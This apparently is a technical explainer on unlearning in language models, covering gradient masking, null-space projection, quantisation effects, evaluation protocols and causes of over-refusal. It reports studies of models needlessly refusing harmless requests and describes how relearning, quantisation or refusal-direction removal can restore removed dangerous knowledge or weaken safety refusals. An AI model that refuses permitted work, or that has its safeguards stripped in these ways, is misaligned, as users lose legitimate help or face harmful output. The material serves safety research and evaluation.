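Training moves each weight against its gradient, so when a weight's unlearning and retain gradients have the same sign, the same move reduces both losses. Suppose three weights have unlearning gradients of 0.5, −0.4 and 0.2 and retain gradients of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3. For a small unlearning step of size η, the retain loss changes by approximately −η times the sum of the products of the paired gradients. Without the mask, the sum is 0.05 − 0.20 + 0.06 = −0.09, so the retain loss rises by 0.09η. The mask blocks the second weight, whose gradients have opposite signs, leaving a sum of 0.11, so the retain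 loss falls by 0.11η. The mask also slows unlearning, so the unlearning loss falls by 0.29η instead of 0.45η.

A gentler rule from research on continual learning removes only the part of the unlearning gradient that opposes the retain gradient, which would leave the retain loss unchanged in this example. MUDMAN tried this rule and found that it helped less than the mask. Since the retain gradient from one batch is noisy, MUDMAN takes its sign from a running average over recent batches. About half of the weights pass the test, roughly as many as expected by chance if the two gradients were unrelated.

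Besides applying the mask, MUDMAN repeatedly trains a copy of the model to recover the unwanted ability and takes the unlearning gradient from that copy. It also rescales the gradients so that unlearning doesn't slow down. Sondej and colleagues removed Python skills and knowledge of molecular biology, then retrained the models on the same material. MUDMAN did 40% better than an adapted version of TAR, an earlier method that also trains against a relearning copy, and the mask accounted for most of the gain. A commenter on the progress report still found the WMDP results surprisingly weak, and the post's author agreed that the drop in accuracy was "underwhelming".

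They also tried to remove a tendency towards cruelty, using questions and answers about animal abuse. The mask helped somewhat, but the relearning copy did not, and the choice of loss had a larger effect than either. They call this a partial success. The same masking rule could apply to the entries of an adapter's matrices A and B, since the argument about signs holds for any trainable number, but in these experiments they masked only the model's own weights. The mask also protects only what is covered by the retain examples used to compute the average.

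### Null-space projection

Null-space projection makes the adapter unable to respond to certain activations. This limit is set before training, whereas disruption masking checks each update as it happens. Null-space projection also comes from continual learning, where it is used to preserve a network's performance on earlier tasks while it learns new ones. The method takes five steps.

1. Run harmless requests through the original model and record the activation h that enters the chosen weight matrix at every token.

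2. Average the products of these activations with themselves to get K = (1/N) Σ hhᵀ, where N is the number of tokens. Each eigenvector of K is a direction, and its eigenvalue is the average squared length of the activations along that direction, which researchers call energy.

3. Keep the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues until they account for a share τ of the total energy, such as 95%. Put them in the columns of a matrix V. The columns have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, so VᵀV = I.

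4. Form P = I − VVᵀ. Multiplying an activation by P removes the part of it that lies along the protected directions.

5. Give the adapter Ph instead of h, while the frozen weights still receive h. The layer's output becomes

W′h = Wh + (α/r)BA(Ph)

If a harmless activation lies entirely within the protected directions, it has the form h = Vc for some vector c. Then

Ph = Vc − V(VᵀV)c = Vc − Vc = 0

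and the adapter adds nothing, whatever A and B contain. After training, the developer can merge (α/r)BAP into the weights, so the projection doesn't slow the model down.

A two-dimensional example shows both the benefit and the cost. Let the typical harmless activation be (3, 4), which has length 5. The protected direction is then v = (0.6, 0.8), and

P = [0.64, −0.48; −0.48, 0.36]

where the semicolon separates the two rows. Take a rank-1 adapter that reads only the first coordinate, so a = (1, 0), and compare how strongly it responds to three activations.

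| Activation | h | Response without projection | Ph | Response with projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical harmless request | (3, 4) | 3 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Unusual harmless request | (3.2, 3.9) | 3.2 | (0.18, −0.13) | 0.18 |
| Harmful request | (4, 3) | 4 | (1.12, −0.84) | 1.12 |

Without projection, the adapter responds about equally to all three activations. With projection, it responds more than six times as strongly to the harmful activation as to the unusual harmless one. But projection also reduces the response to the harmful activation from 4 to 1.12, so the adapter must be 3.6 times as strong to push as hard as before. At that strength, the unusual harmless request gets a push of 0.63. The guarantee is exact only inside the protected directions, and training can amplify whatever remains outside them.

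The harmful activation also resembles the harmless one so closely that only 8% of its energy remains after the projection, even though half of the dimensions are still free. Whether unlearning will work therefore depends mainly on how much of the harmful activation lies in the free dimensions, rather than on how many of them there are.

### Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning

Ju and colleagues estimated the protected directions from a general retain set, and their ablation suggested that the projection helped preserve retained answers. In *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, Ronchetti (2026) argues that general text protects general abilities but not answers to the harmless requests closest to the harmful ones. Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning (OBU) instead estimates the directions from a boundary set.

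The boundary set came from ConceptGuard, a benchmark that pairs harmful requests with harmless ones from the same field. Ronchetti used the harmless halves of 2,076 pairs to build P and kept 519 pairs for testing. The forget set was 800 passages about computer security from the WMDP project. Training ran for 100 updates and maximised the cross-entropy on these passages, using the tanh cap described earlier with c = 5. It included no refusals and no retain loss, so the projection was the only explicit protection for harmless behaviour.

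Ronchetti first measured where harmless activations occupy the smallest share of dimensions. For the attention output matrices, the share needed for 95% of the energy fell from 11.7% in the first quarter of the layers to 8.0% in the last. The share was slightly smaller for the feed-forward matrices, but their inputs are several times wider, so computing the projection needs far more memory. OBU therefore puts its adapters on the attention outputs in the last quarter of the layers. Ronchetti based this choice on the dimension measurements and memory use, not on a comparison of unlearning results between layers or modules.

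The headline figure of 92% free dimensions is probably also too high for the experiments. It came from 100 harmless requests, whereas the final projection used 2,076. In a separate measurement at other points in the network, the protected share of dimensions rose from 4.0% with 10 requests to 16.0% with 100 and 26.6% with 500.

In Qwen3.5-4B, the adapters cover the last 8 layers. Each matrix has 4,096 inputs and 2,560 outputs, so at rank 8 the adapters have 8 × 8 × (4,096 + 2,560) = 425,984 trainable numbers, about 0.01% of the model. The table shows the results for four models with τ = 95%. Harmful compliance is calculated from two figures in the paper, as compliance on harmless requests minus the *separation score*. The separation score is the gap between compliance on harmless requests and on matched harmful ones.

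| Model | Harmful compliance | Harmless compliance | WMDP security accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.5% → 3.9% | 100% → 100% | 49.3% → 48.0% | 73.9% → 72.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 30.6% → 23.3% | 100% → 100% | 41.1% → 40.6% | 57.1% → 56.3% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 98.8% → 99.6% | 100% → 100% | 42.7% → 42.1% | 58.0% → 58.2% |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 78.0% → 66.9% | 99.6% → 99.8% | 38.4% → 28.1% | 52.4% → 32.3% |

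Qwen's harmful compliance fell by more than four-fifths, although nobody trained it to refuse. Ronchetti's explanation is that Qwen already refused most harmful requests, so making technical text less likely shifted probability to the refusals. This agrees with how gradient ascent changes the logits, where the most likely alternative gains the most. SmolLM3 almost never refused before training, so refusals were not a likely alternative, and its harmful compliance did not fall.

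Even in Qwen, multiple-choice accuracy fell by only 1.3 points, and Ronchetti concludes that OBU mainly steers the model toward refusal without erasing the facts. Someone who had narrowed a problem down to a few options could still ask the model to pick the right one.

The method failed badly on Granite. WMDP accuracy approached the 25% expected from guessing, but MMLU fell by 20 points and the model still complied with two-thirds of harmful requests. Its compliance with harmless requests rose slightly to 99.8%, but that score measures only whether the model refuses, so it can stay high even when the model loses much of its competence. Protecting 99% of the energy instead limited the damage, with MMLU at 43.3% and harmful compliance at 60.5%. The 99% setting was also slightly better on Qwen, with harmful compliance of 3.5% and almost no loss on MMLU.

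Ronchetti also tried a version without training, which subtracts the main directions of the harmful activations from the weights after projecting out the harmless directions. It left Qwen's harmful compliance at 22.2% and raised Gemma's from 30.6% to 40.9%.

### Did the projection help?

Before training, harmless compliance was at or near 100% in all four models. A high score after training shows that training caused no refusals on these requests, but it is evidence that projection prevented them only if an adapter trained without projection scores lower. Ronchetti trained an adapter without projection on Qwen, and it also left harmless compliance unchanged. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that projection prevents over-refusal. The comparison also doesn't include MMLU, so it can't show whether projection protected general knowledge.

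The next table shows harmful compliance for the two adapters, with and without priming, which is Ronchetti's term for placing harmless questions and answers before the request.

| Version of Qwen3.5-4B | No examples | One | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.9% | 37.4% | 19.3% | 16.0% |
| Adapter with projection | 1.5% | 15.8% | 12.1% | 10.4% |
| Adapter without projection | 4.2% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

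(The paper gives two sets of figures for the same model and setting. The first column should match the 22.5% and 3.9% above, and the paper does not explain the difference.)

On direct requests, the projected adapter complied with 8 of 519 and the ordinary adapter with 22. With examples added, the ordinary adapter did far better. Ronchetti's explanation is that the ordinary adapter had damaged the model's ability to read the harmless examples, an ability the projection preserves. That is possible, and a nonsensical answer might also count as non-compliance. But if the ordinary adapter did disrupt the model's reading of harmless text, the model's answers to harmless requests after the same examples should also have been worse. The paper doesn't report testing this.

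The claim that OBU resists relearning has weaker support still. Ronchetti trained each model for 100 steps on 200 unseen passages about computer security and tracked its multiple-choice accuracy, which was 49.4% originally. The ordinary adapter's score started at 47.3%, had recovered half of its loss after 30 steps and reached 49.8% at the end. The projected adapter's score started at 48.2% and didn't recover. These are differences of one or two percentage points on 1,987 questions, where the sampling error of a single score is

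√(0.49 × 0.51 / 1987) ≈ 1.1 percentage points.

Asking the same questions each time makes changes within a model somewhat easier to detect than this figure implies. But the projected model had lost only about 24 correct answers, so it had very little to relearn. Ronchetti acknowledges the narrow margin and recommends longer tests.

### Do the changes survive compression?

Limiting where an adapter acts may also affect whether its changes survive quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values. If the largest weight in a group is 0.8, these values are 0.1 apart, compared with 0.00625 at 8 bits. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.232 to 0.235, rounding to 8 bits gives 0.231 before and 0.238 after, so the change survives. Rounding to 4 bits erases it, because both values become 0.2. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*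 (2024) reported that unlearned models tended to recover forgotten text at 4 bits, while 8-bit models behaved much like the unquantised ones.

Full training usually spreads small changes over every weight. In *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) expected unlearning with adapters to survive quantisation better, because adapters can be trained at higher learning rates and concentrate the change. They trained Llama-2-7B to forget either the Harry Potter novels or a set of BBC news articles, merged the adapters into the weights and quantised the model. They tested four losses, each combining gradient ascent (GA) or NPO with either ordinary training on the retain set (GDR) or a penalty for diverging from the original model's predictions (KLR). The table gives scores for answering questions about the novels, which should be low,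 and about related material, which should stay high. Each cell shows the score before and after 4-bit quantisation.

| Loss | Forgotten, full training | Forgotten, adapter | Retained, full training | Retained, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 47.1 → 36.4 | – | 69.6 → 51.1 | – |
| GA + GDR | 36.3 → 28.8 | 37.7 → 26.4 | 68.7 → 53.8 | 61.9 → 53.2 |
| GA + KLR | 34.6 → 23.6 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 62.1 → 44.1 | 62.2 → 50.3 |
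| NPO + GDR | 33.4 → 25.6 | 36.6 → 36.6 | 60.1 → 50.2 | 59.7 → 58.1 |
| NPO + KLR | 31.2 → 26.0 | 26.5 → 24.3 | 60.3 → 48.5 | 41.8 → 42.0 |

The fully trained models show little sign of the failure that adapters were supposed to prevent, in which quantisation restores forgotten material. Their scores for that material fell at 4 bits in every row. Part of the fall is general damage from quantisation, since the original model's score fell too, but comparing them with the quantised original leads to much the same conclusion. On the novels, they scored 66% to 77% of the original's score before quantisation and 65% to 79% of the quantised original's score afterwards.

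Adapters mainly helped models retain knowledge. Across both datasets, the quantised adapter models had higher retained scores in five of eight comparisons, by 2.4 to 7.9 points, and lower scores in the other three, by 0.6 to 6.5 points. Adapters worked best with GA and KLR on the novels, where the forgotten score stayed at zero. With NPO and GDR, however, the quantised adapter model answered questions about the novels as well as the quantised original, although it reproduced far less of their text. On the news articles, the same combination led to less forgetting with an adapter than with full training, both before and after quantisation.

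With some unlearning methods, quantisation brings back forgotten material. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, the score for questions about the news articles rose 9.4 points to 28.8 at 4 bits, still below the 35.4 of a quantised model retrained without the articles. Small updates may not be the only cause. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) traces the problem to directions in which a tiny change to the weights sharply changes how much the model has forgotten, so rounding errors alone can undo the forgetting. Its remedy trains selected layers toward solutions less sensitive to these errors. *QUAIL* (2026) instead changes the loss to require a margin between logits that should be wide enough to survive rounding.

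## Measuring lost capability and comparing methods fairly

Granite refused almost no harmless requests after unlearning, but its MMLU score fell by 20 points. Each of the usual tests can miss damage in this way, so a developer needs several and should run each on the original model first for comparison.

| What to measure | Typical test | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Broad knowledge | Multiple-choice accuracy on MMLU | Written answers that have turned into nonsense |
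| Subjects next to the removed one | MMLU's biology questions, after unlearning dangerous biology | Damage in neighbouring subjects that the test doesn't cover |
| Fluency | Perplexity on retained answers, counts of repeated phrases | Fluent answers that are wrong |
| Instruction following | IFEval, which checks requirements such as a set length | Lost knowledge |
| Refusals that should remain | Harmful requests from outside the forget set | Nonsense that a classifier counts as a refusal |

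Needless refusals of harmless requests require tests of their own.

### Multiple-choice scores and written answers

In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) used 12 methods to remove dangerous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On one question about viruses, the original model picked the right option, while the NPO and RMU models both picked the same wrong one, so a multiple-choice test would score the two methods equally on it. When they had to write out an answer, the NPO model printed "@nate" over and over, and the RMU model wrote "it is not the way it is added by someone".

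Fan and colleagues then had another model judge whether each written answer implied the correct one. This was true of 70% of the original model's answers, 16% of RMU's, 2% of NPO's and none of SimNPO's. The suppression losses' lower scores don't by themselves show that they work better, because nonsense doesn't imply the correct answer either. NPO had pushed the logits of all four option letters down to similar low values, and the tokens it now ranked highest belonged to malformed text. The suppression methods also did much worse than RMU on IFEval and GSM8K (a set of school maths problems), which test general ability through written answers.

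Fan and colleagues report that this gap mostly did not show up in multiple-choice tests of general ability. In their own quantisation experiment, however, MMLU scores did reflect some of the damage. Before compression, the NPO model scored 46% on MMLU and the RMU model 60%, although their accuracy on dangerous biology was almost the same. MMLU scores can also hide a method's strengths. Preference training toward refusals did no better on MMLU than the suppression losses, but it kept IFEval and GSM8K scores close to the original model's.

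The baseline model may also have lost capability before unlearning starts. On TOFU and a benchmark of news articles, researchers first train a model on the material it is later meant to forget. Fan and colleagues found that this training alone substantially reduced instruction following. General ability on these benchmarks is therefore a poor guide to how much ability an ordinary model would lose through unlearning.

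The survey *Generative Model Unlearning* (2025) warns that an average can also hide lost capability in areas close to the removal target. MMLU covers 57 subjects, so if they all count equally, a 30-point drop in one lowers the average by only about half a point. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) therefore reports accuracy on the related subjects separately.

Putting a harmless question in a suspicious context can also reveal a difference between methods that the same kind of test would otherwise miss. *RA²* (2026) put WMDP text in front of 500 MMLU questions and compared the wording of each unlearned model's answers with the original model's. The overlap was 28% for RMU and 44% for the paper's proposed method. On another set of 500 questions, the overlap was 49% for both.

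### Losing refusals that should remain

Unlearning can weaken refusals that earlier safety training installed. In *Revocable Learned State via Process Sidecars*, Sweeney (2026) trained small Qwen and Llama models in three stages with rank-8 adapters. The models first learned a public skill, then learned secret codes for named projects, and finally learned to refuse requests about those projects. Sweeney then tried to remove the secrets. Ideally, the result would match a reference model that had the same safety training but never learned the secrets.

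For each model, Sweeney measured a refusal margin, m = log p(refusal) − log p(compliance), on requests about the projects. *Refusal closure* is

closure = (m_edited − m_unedited) / (m_reference − m_unedited)

This score measures how far the removal has moved the model from its starting point toward the reference. A score of 1 means the model has reached the reference, 0 means its tendency to refuse hasn't changed, and a negative score means it is less likely to refuse than before. Suppose the unedited model has a margin of 10 and the reference has a margin of 12. An edited model with a margin of 11 scores 0.5, and one with a margin of 4 scores −3.

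Gradient ascent scored between −15 and −33 on a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and between −33 and −55 on one with 1.5 billion, depending on the loss weights. In five further runs on the larger model, it averaged −43.4, even though the loss included terms for the public skill and safety. NPO averaged −1.33 on that model, doing far less damage but still leaving refusals weaker than before. RMU scored close to zero, but it left the secrets easy to recover, and Sweeney did not tune it much.

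Sweeney's explanation uses the safety loss L_S, which is low when the model refuses as it should. If unlearning moves the weights by a small step η in the direction d, the safety loss changes by about

ΔL_S ≈ η (g · d) + (η²/2) dᵀHd

where g is the gradient of the safety loss and H is the matrix of its second derivatives. Safety training has already brought g close to zero, so the first term is small. If the loss curves upward along d, the second term is positive and the step weakens the refusals. This predicts the direction of the damage but not its size. The size is hard to interpret anyway, because closure divides by the gap between two models, and a small gap produces large scores. A closure of −43 doesn't reveal how many requests the model would actually answer.

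A model that loses refusals on one subject can also lose them on others. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that deliberately removing refusals about cybersecurity from Mistral and Qwen models also made them refuse less often on other safety topics. Adding retain data restored most of the lost refusals, but not always all of them. A test of wanted refusals should therefore include subjects unrelated to the forget set.

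### How the choice of checkpoint decides the result

The damage also depends on when training stops. Makovska and Fletcher (2026) studied this in *Between Suppression and Collapse* using LENS, a test of whether a model still endorses a political narrative after unlearning. The two narratives were that NATO expansion forced Russia to invade Ukraine and that the United States exploits Taiwan and will abandon it. The forget sets contained the models' own answers endorsing these narratives.

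Makovska and Fletcher trained adapters on four models with about 12 billion weights, using gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO and a version of gradient ascent with extra retention terms. The adapters had rank 8, a scaling constant α of 16, a dropout rate of 0.05 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. Training ran for up to 260 steps, with a checkpoint (a copy of the adapter) saved every 10 steps. Answers from early checkpoints often still endorsed the narrative, while those from late checkpoints were often empty or repetitive. Most of the useful checkpoints came between these two stages.

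To find them, LENS asks for the narrative directly, then attributes it to commentators, then sets it beside a competing explanation. A classifier labels the answers that endorse it, and other checks flag broken output, such as empty answers and repeated phrases. The selection score is

SCE = s(1 − g)²

where s is the fall in endorsing answers as a share of the original number, and g is the share of answers that are broken. Makovska and Fletcher give an example in which 40 of 50 original answers endorse the narrative. After unlearning, 10 usable answers still do and 5 answers are broken. Then s = 0.75, g = 0.1 and the score is 0.61. If a later checkpoint gave no endorsing answers but half of its output was broken, it would score only 0.25. Someone who looked only at the number of endorsements would choose the later checkpoint.

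The score doesn't cover everything that matters. The table shows four of the selected checkpoints in English. Perplexity is measured on fixed answers from the retain set, and the "before" values are calculated from the reported changes in cross-entropy.

| Model and narrative | Loss and step | SCE | MMLU change | Perplexity on retained answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, Taiwan | Gradient difference, 220 | 0.98 | −1.0 points | 1.5 → 1.7 |
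| Qwen, NATO | Gradient difference, 250 | 0.87 | −0.7 | 1.3 → 1.4 |
| Lapa, NATO | Gradient ascent with retention terms, 130 | 0.93 | −2.0 | 1.4 → 153 |
| TAIDE, Taiwan | Gradient ascent, 250 | 1.00 | −1.3 | 1.9 → 220 |

The TAIDE checkpoint has a perfect score and a small loss on MMLU, yet it has become extremely unlikely to give the answers it was supposed to keep. Gemma's checkpoint has almost the same score, but its likelihood of giving those answers has hardly changed. The formula also has no term for refusals, which Makovska and Fletcher report separately. Answers can be poor even when the harmful behaviour is suppressed. When asked why NATO expansion forced Russia into conflict, another Gemma checkpoint replied: "Russia said they were, but Ukraine wasn't joining, nor planned to."

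The selection is noisy, too. Makovska and Fletcher ranked up to 26 checkpoints per run on only 15 answers each, so the top checkpoint may have won partly by luck. They then evaluated it on 150 answers, but these included answers to the prompts used for selection. Among the hand-labelled answers that the classifier marked as endorsing the narrative, 26% did not make it their main explanation.

### Why methods need to be compared at the same cost

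Different methods need different settings to reach the same strength, so a shared learning rate or number of steps doesn't make a comparison fair. Raising the learning rate or the weight on forgetting usually removes more of the target, but *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports that doing so often breaks the model.

The choice of settings can even reverse a ranking. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared RMU with KL Min on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. KL Min combines gradient ascent with a penalty for diverging from the original model. RMU clearly won at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, where KL Min seemed to do nothing, but KL Min won by a wide margin at 5 × 10⁻⁵.

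A trade-off curve avoids this by showing each method at many strengths. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, three runs start from a model that complies with 60% of harmful requests and scores 60% on a knowledge test. Each column gives the points on one run's curve, showing the rate of harmful compliance at each loss of accuracy.

| Accuracy lost (invented) | Run A | Run B | Run C | Lowest compliance |
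|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 30% | 45% | 55% | A |
| 1 point | 22% | 35% | 50% | A |
| 2 points | 20% | 15% | 40% | B |
| 5 points | 19% | 12% | 3% | C |

A is best for a developer who can accept a loss of one point, B for a loss of two and C for a loss of five. If someone stopped A at a one-point loss and C at a five-point loss, C would look stronger and A gentler, mainly because of where each run stopped.

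Reducing the curve to a single score still requires a choice about how to weigh the harmful compliance removed against the accuracy lost. *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a benchmark of unlearning methods, tunes them by the harmonic mean of a forgetting score and a general ability score. Applied to the share of harmful compliance removed and the share of accuracy kept, this rule gives 0.77 for A, which loses one point of accuracy, 0.84 for B, which loses two, and 0.93 for C, which loses five. C scores highest despite losing the most accuracy because the share of accuracy kept varies only from 92% to 99%, while the share of compliance removed varies much more.

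Averages can hide a serious loss in the same way. Chew and colleagues tuned nine methods separately and ranked them on LLaVA by average retained score minus average forgotten score. Gradient difference came first, even though its accuracy on retained multiple-choice questions about images fell from 72% to 48%. Gains on other question types outweighed this loss in the average. Those gains probably arose because training taught the model the expected form of answer.

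Another approach is to fix the cost and compare the benefit. *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* proposes mixing the weights from before and after unlearning until the methods perform equally well on retained data. With an adapter, the mixture is simply

W′ = W + m(α/r)BA

where m lies between 0 and 1, so the developer only has to turn the adapter down. *GRU* (2025) uses this to compare methods at 85%, 90% and 95% of the original retained performance. *OpenUnlearning* objects that the procedure relies on one measure, extraction strength, and ignores whether answers to forget-set questions are still fluent. A developer could apply the same mixing with several measures.

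Simple thresholds are easier to apply but can be lax. *CALIBURN* (2026) counts a method as satisfactory if it achieves over 80% of RMU's forgetting and loses no more than 15% of general performance. If that is a relative loss, a model could fall from 58% to 50% on MMLU and still pass. Sweeney's stricter rule rejects any edit that leaves the secret too easy to identify, loses more than a tenth of the skill score, or leaves a model that prefers refusal on fewer than 99% of validation requests. It then selects the remaining edit with the largest refusal margin.

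### Giving the reference model the same update

*Not All Change Is Damage* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) proposes update-matched unlearning for models that people will fine-tune again after release. "Matched" here does not refer to equalising the strengths of two methods. After unlearning, a model should resist relearning the removed material but still be able to learn new tasks. A relearning test alone cannot show both, because a model that has become bad at learning anything would also pass.

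Existing defences simulate relearning during training while trying to preserve useful behaviour. One way to preserve this behaviour is to keep the model, after a simulated update Δ, close to the original unlearned model θ₀ on retained data, but this also penalises useful changes that Δ would make in any model. Li and colleagues instead apply the same Δ to θ₀ and compare the updated defended model with θ₀ + Δ. Changes common to both cancel, so the retention loss penalises only what the defence has added. The defence is a LoRA adapter, and the developer chooses among its checkpoints by briefly testing how well each learns a new task.

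The table shows their sweep of the retention weight for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on TOFU. Relearning is the highest score on the other forget-set questions after retraining on 10% of the set. The new task is classifying news articles. Without any defence, the model scored 45.4 on relearning and 82.0% on the new task.

| Retention weight | Relearning, fixed reference | Relearning, updated reference | New task, fixed reference | New task, updated reference |
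|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44.1 | 42.9 | 81.4% | 82.6% |
| 0.3 | 31.1 | 30.1 | 80.3% | 83.7% |
| 1 | 23.9 | 25.0 | 78.9% | 85.2% |
| 3 | 9.7 | 11.3 | 74.4% | 84.6% |

The comparison is fair because relearning is similar in each row. As resistance increases, accuracy on the new task keeps falling with the fixed reference but stays above the undefended model's with the updated reference. Comparing several rows, rather than just one, rules out the possibility that the fixed reference merely had the wrong weight.

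Across two benchmarks and two models, the method reduced relearning by an average of 28.8 points when added to gradient difference, RMU or KLUE, a method that changes selected neurons. With NPO, the reduction was only 3 to 4 points because those models relearned little even without the added method. With the first three methods, news classification accuracy rose by an average of 3.5 points. Li and colleagues had used that task to choose checkpoints, but accuracy also rose by 2.4 to 3.6 points on three tasks they had not used for this purpose. The evidence is limited to models with 3 to 4 billion weights, and the TOFU forget set has only 40 questions.

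### Chance differences and new examples

Two runs with identical settings can differ because of random seeds, the numbers that determine matters such as the order of the data. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, separated variation between starting models from variation between unlearning runs on the same model. With I starting models and J runs on each, the variance of the average result is

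(σ²_start + σ²_unlearn / J) / I

Repeating unlearning on the same starting model reduces the variance between unlearning runs (σ²_unlearn), but not the variance between starting models (σ²_start). For one method of removing classes from image classifiers, σ²_start was 38.6 and σ²_unlearn was 22.9 for accuracy on the forgotten class. Ten runs on a single starting model therefore give a standard error of 6.4 percentage points, whereas one run on each of ten starting models gives 2.5. Most of the evidence comes from image models, with a smaller check on language models. A developer who wants to fix one particular model doesn't need to test others, but showing that one method is generally better than another requires more than one starting model.

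Evaluating models on their training examples can overstate the results, since Chew and colleagues found that models could look better at both forgetting and retaining on those examples than on new ones. They also found that NPO removed recently added facts within one pass over the data, while facts from the original training faded much more slowly. This is a reason for caution about results on TOFU, whose facts are all recent additions.

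Sweeney's own method subtracts the weight changes that stored the secrets and corrects for the later safety training. In a repeat with new seeds and fresh data, it preserved refusals better than plain subtraction in all 70 trials, but its average advantage on Llama fell from 0.33 to 0.24.

### A measurement protocol

1. Run every test on the original model, including written answers, neighbouring subjects and harmful requests outside the forget set. Keep the raw outputs as well as the scores.

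2. Train each setting with at least five seeds and report the spread. For a general claim about a method, use several starting models too.

3. Sweep the strength of each method separately, with the same number of settings for each, and save checkpoints along the way. *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (2025) gives every method 100 settings with five seeds each. A smaller sweep is still useful if it covers the range from almost no effect to visible damage.

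4. Write down the selection rule before looking at the results. For example, choose the lowest harmful compliance among checkpoints that lose at most one point on MMLU and two on IFEval, keep at least 99% of the wanted refusals, and raise perplexity on retained answers by no more than 10%. Apply it to validation examples only.

5. Test the chosen checkpoints once on requests, rewordings and subjects that played no part in training or selection. Have a person read a random sample of the answers, and publish the whole trade-off curve alongside the chosen point.

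## Why models start refusing harmless requests, and how to measure it

Training a model to refuse one kind of request often makes it refuse others. After López-Ávila and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful political requests, it also refused most of the harmless requests in a general test. This effect can have several causes, and more than one may apply to the same adapter.

### Training only on refusals

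If a training set contains only harmful requests and refusals, a model that refuses everything fits it perfectly. No example penalises a needless refusal, so training doesn't teach the model when not to refuse.

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, measured how the effect depends on the amount of safety data. They trained rank-4 adapters on LLaMA 7B with 20,000 ordinary instructions and up to 2,000 harmful ones, most of them paired with refusals. Adding 500 to 1,000 harmful examples made the model's answers much safer. With 2,000, more than half of its answers to 50 harmless questions showed what they call exaggerated safety. Their example of a question such a model might reject is "How can I kill weeds?"

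The harmful examples made up only 9% of the largest training set, so a large supply of ordinary instructions did not prevent over-refusal. Probably few of those instructions mentioned killing or weapons, so the model would have learned how to treat such words mainly from refusals. Standard tests did not reveal the problem. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions about short passages was 77.2% without safety data and 77.1% with 2,000 safety examples.

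### Shared vocabulary

Programmers often ask how to "kill" a process, meaning to stop a running program. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contrasts the harmless request to "kill a Python process" with the harmful request to "kill a person". A model trained mostly on harmful uses of "kill" may refuse both. Röttger and colleagues call this lexical overfitting. The unlearned model that broke down at the word "Challenger" failed in a similar way.

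Röttger and colleagues tested Llama 2 70B Chat with its original system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's message. The model fully refused 38% of 250 harmless questions and partly refused another 21.6%. It would not explain how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty, even though its answer acknowledged that the question might be about a game, so lexical overfitting (overreacting to words like "kill") explains the refusal only partly. Meta has not published the training data, so the researchers could not check whether such words appeared there mostly in harmful requests.

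A system prompt can also cause over-refusal without any training. Removing Llama's system prompt reduced full refusals from 38% to 14%, while adding a safety prompt to Mistral-7B-Instruct raised them from 0.8% to 9.6%. A developer who tests a model before and after adding an adapter should therefore use the same system prompt both times.

### Shared internal representations

A model may refuse one task on a sensitive text but perform another on the same text, so vocabulary can't be the only cause of over-refusal. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct harmless tasks that involved sensitive text, such as translating a question about making chlorine gas. The model refused 37% of translation requests and 24% of requests for keywords, but less than 2% of requests to label parts of speech or shuffle the words.

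In the middle layers, the model's activations formed groups according to the task. Over-refused requests lay inside the group for their own task, close to requests the model had answered, rather than with the harmful requests it had refused. The silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher for better-separated groups, was 0.45 for the tasks but only 0.17 for refused and answered requests within a task.

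This arrangement makes it hard to fix over-refusal by removing a single refusal direction. If r is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, the usual method changes each activation h to

h′ = h − (h · r)r

which removes the part of h that lies along r. Maskey and colleagues estimated r from refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones. Removing it cut over-refusal from 55% to 25%, but it also cut refusals of harmful requests from 65% to 20%. The model lost 45 percentage points of wanted refusals in exchange for a reduction of 30 points in needless ones.

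They also estimated an over-refusal direction by taking the difference between harmless requests that the model refused and those it answered. Its cosine similarity with r was 0.41 at one layer, so removing r leaves √(1 − 0.41²), or 91%, of its length. The remaining part also varied by task. A single direction accounted for 79.7% of the harmful-refusal directions found in different tasks, but only 46.9% of the over-refusal directions.

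The result is much weaker outside Llama. In Qwen2.5-7B, a single direction accounted for 78.9% of the harmful-refusal directions and 74.6% of the over-refusal directions. In Gemma-3-4B, the figures were 73.5% and 67.3%. The two kinds of direction had a cosine similarity of 0.90 in Gemma, so removing one would remove most of the other. The main Llama experiment used only 48 over-refused requests, all from two tasks. It also counted any refusal to translate or classify a text as over-refusal, however harmful the text was, and some developers would want their model to refuse a few of those requests.

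### Steering along a general refusal direction

Developers can cause over-refusal directly by using a refusal direction as the target for unlearning. *Beyond Forgetting* tested this by changing the activations for dangerous biology and computer security texts. If h_0 is the original model's activation, the target was

h_0 + c·v

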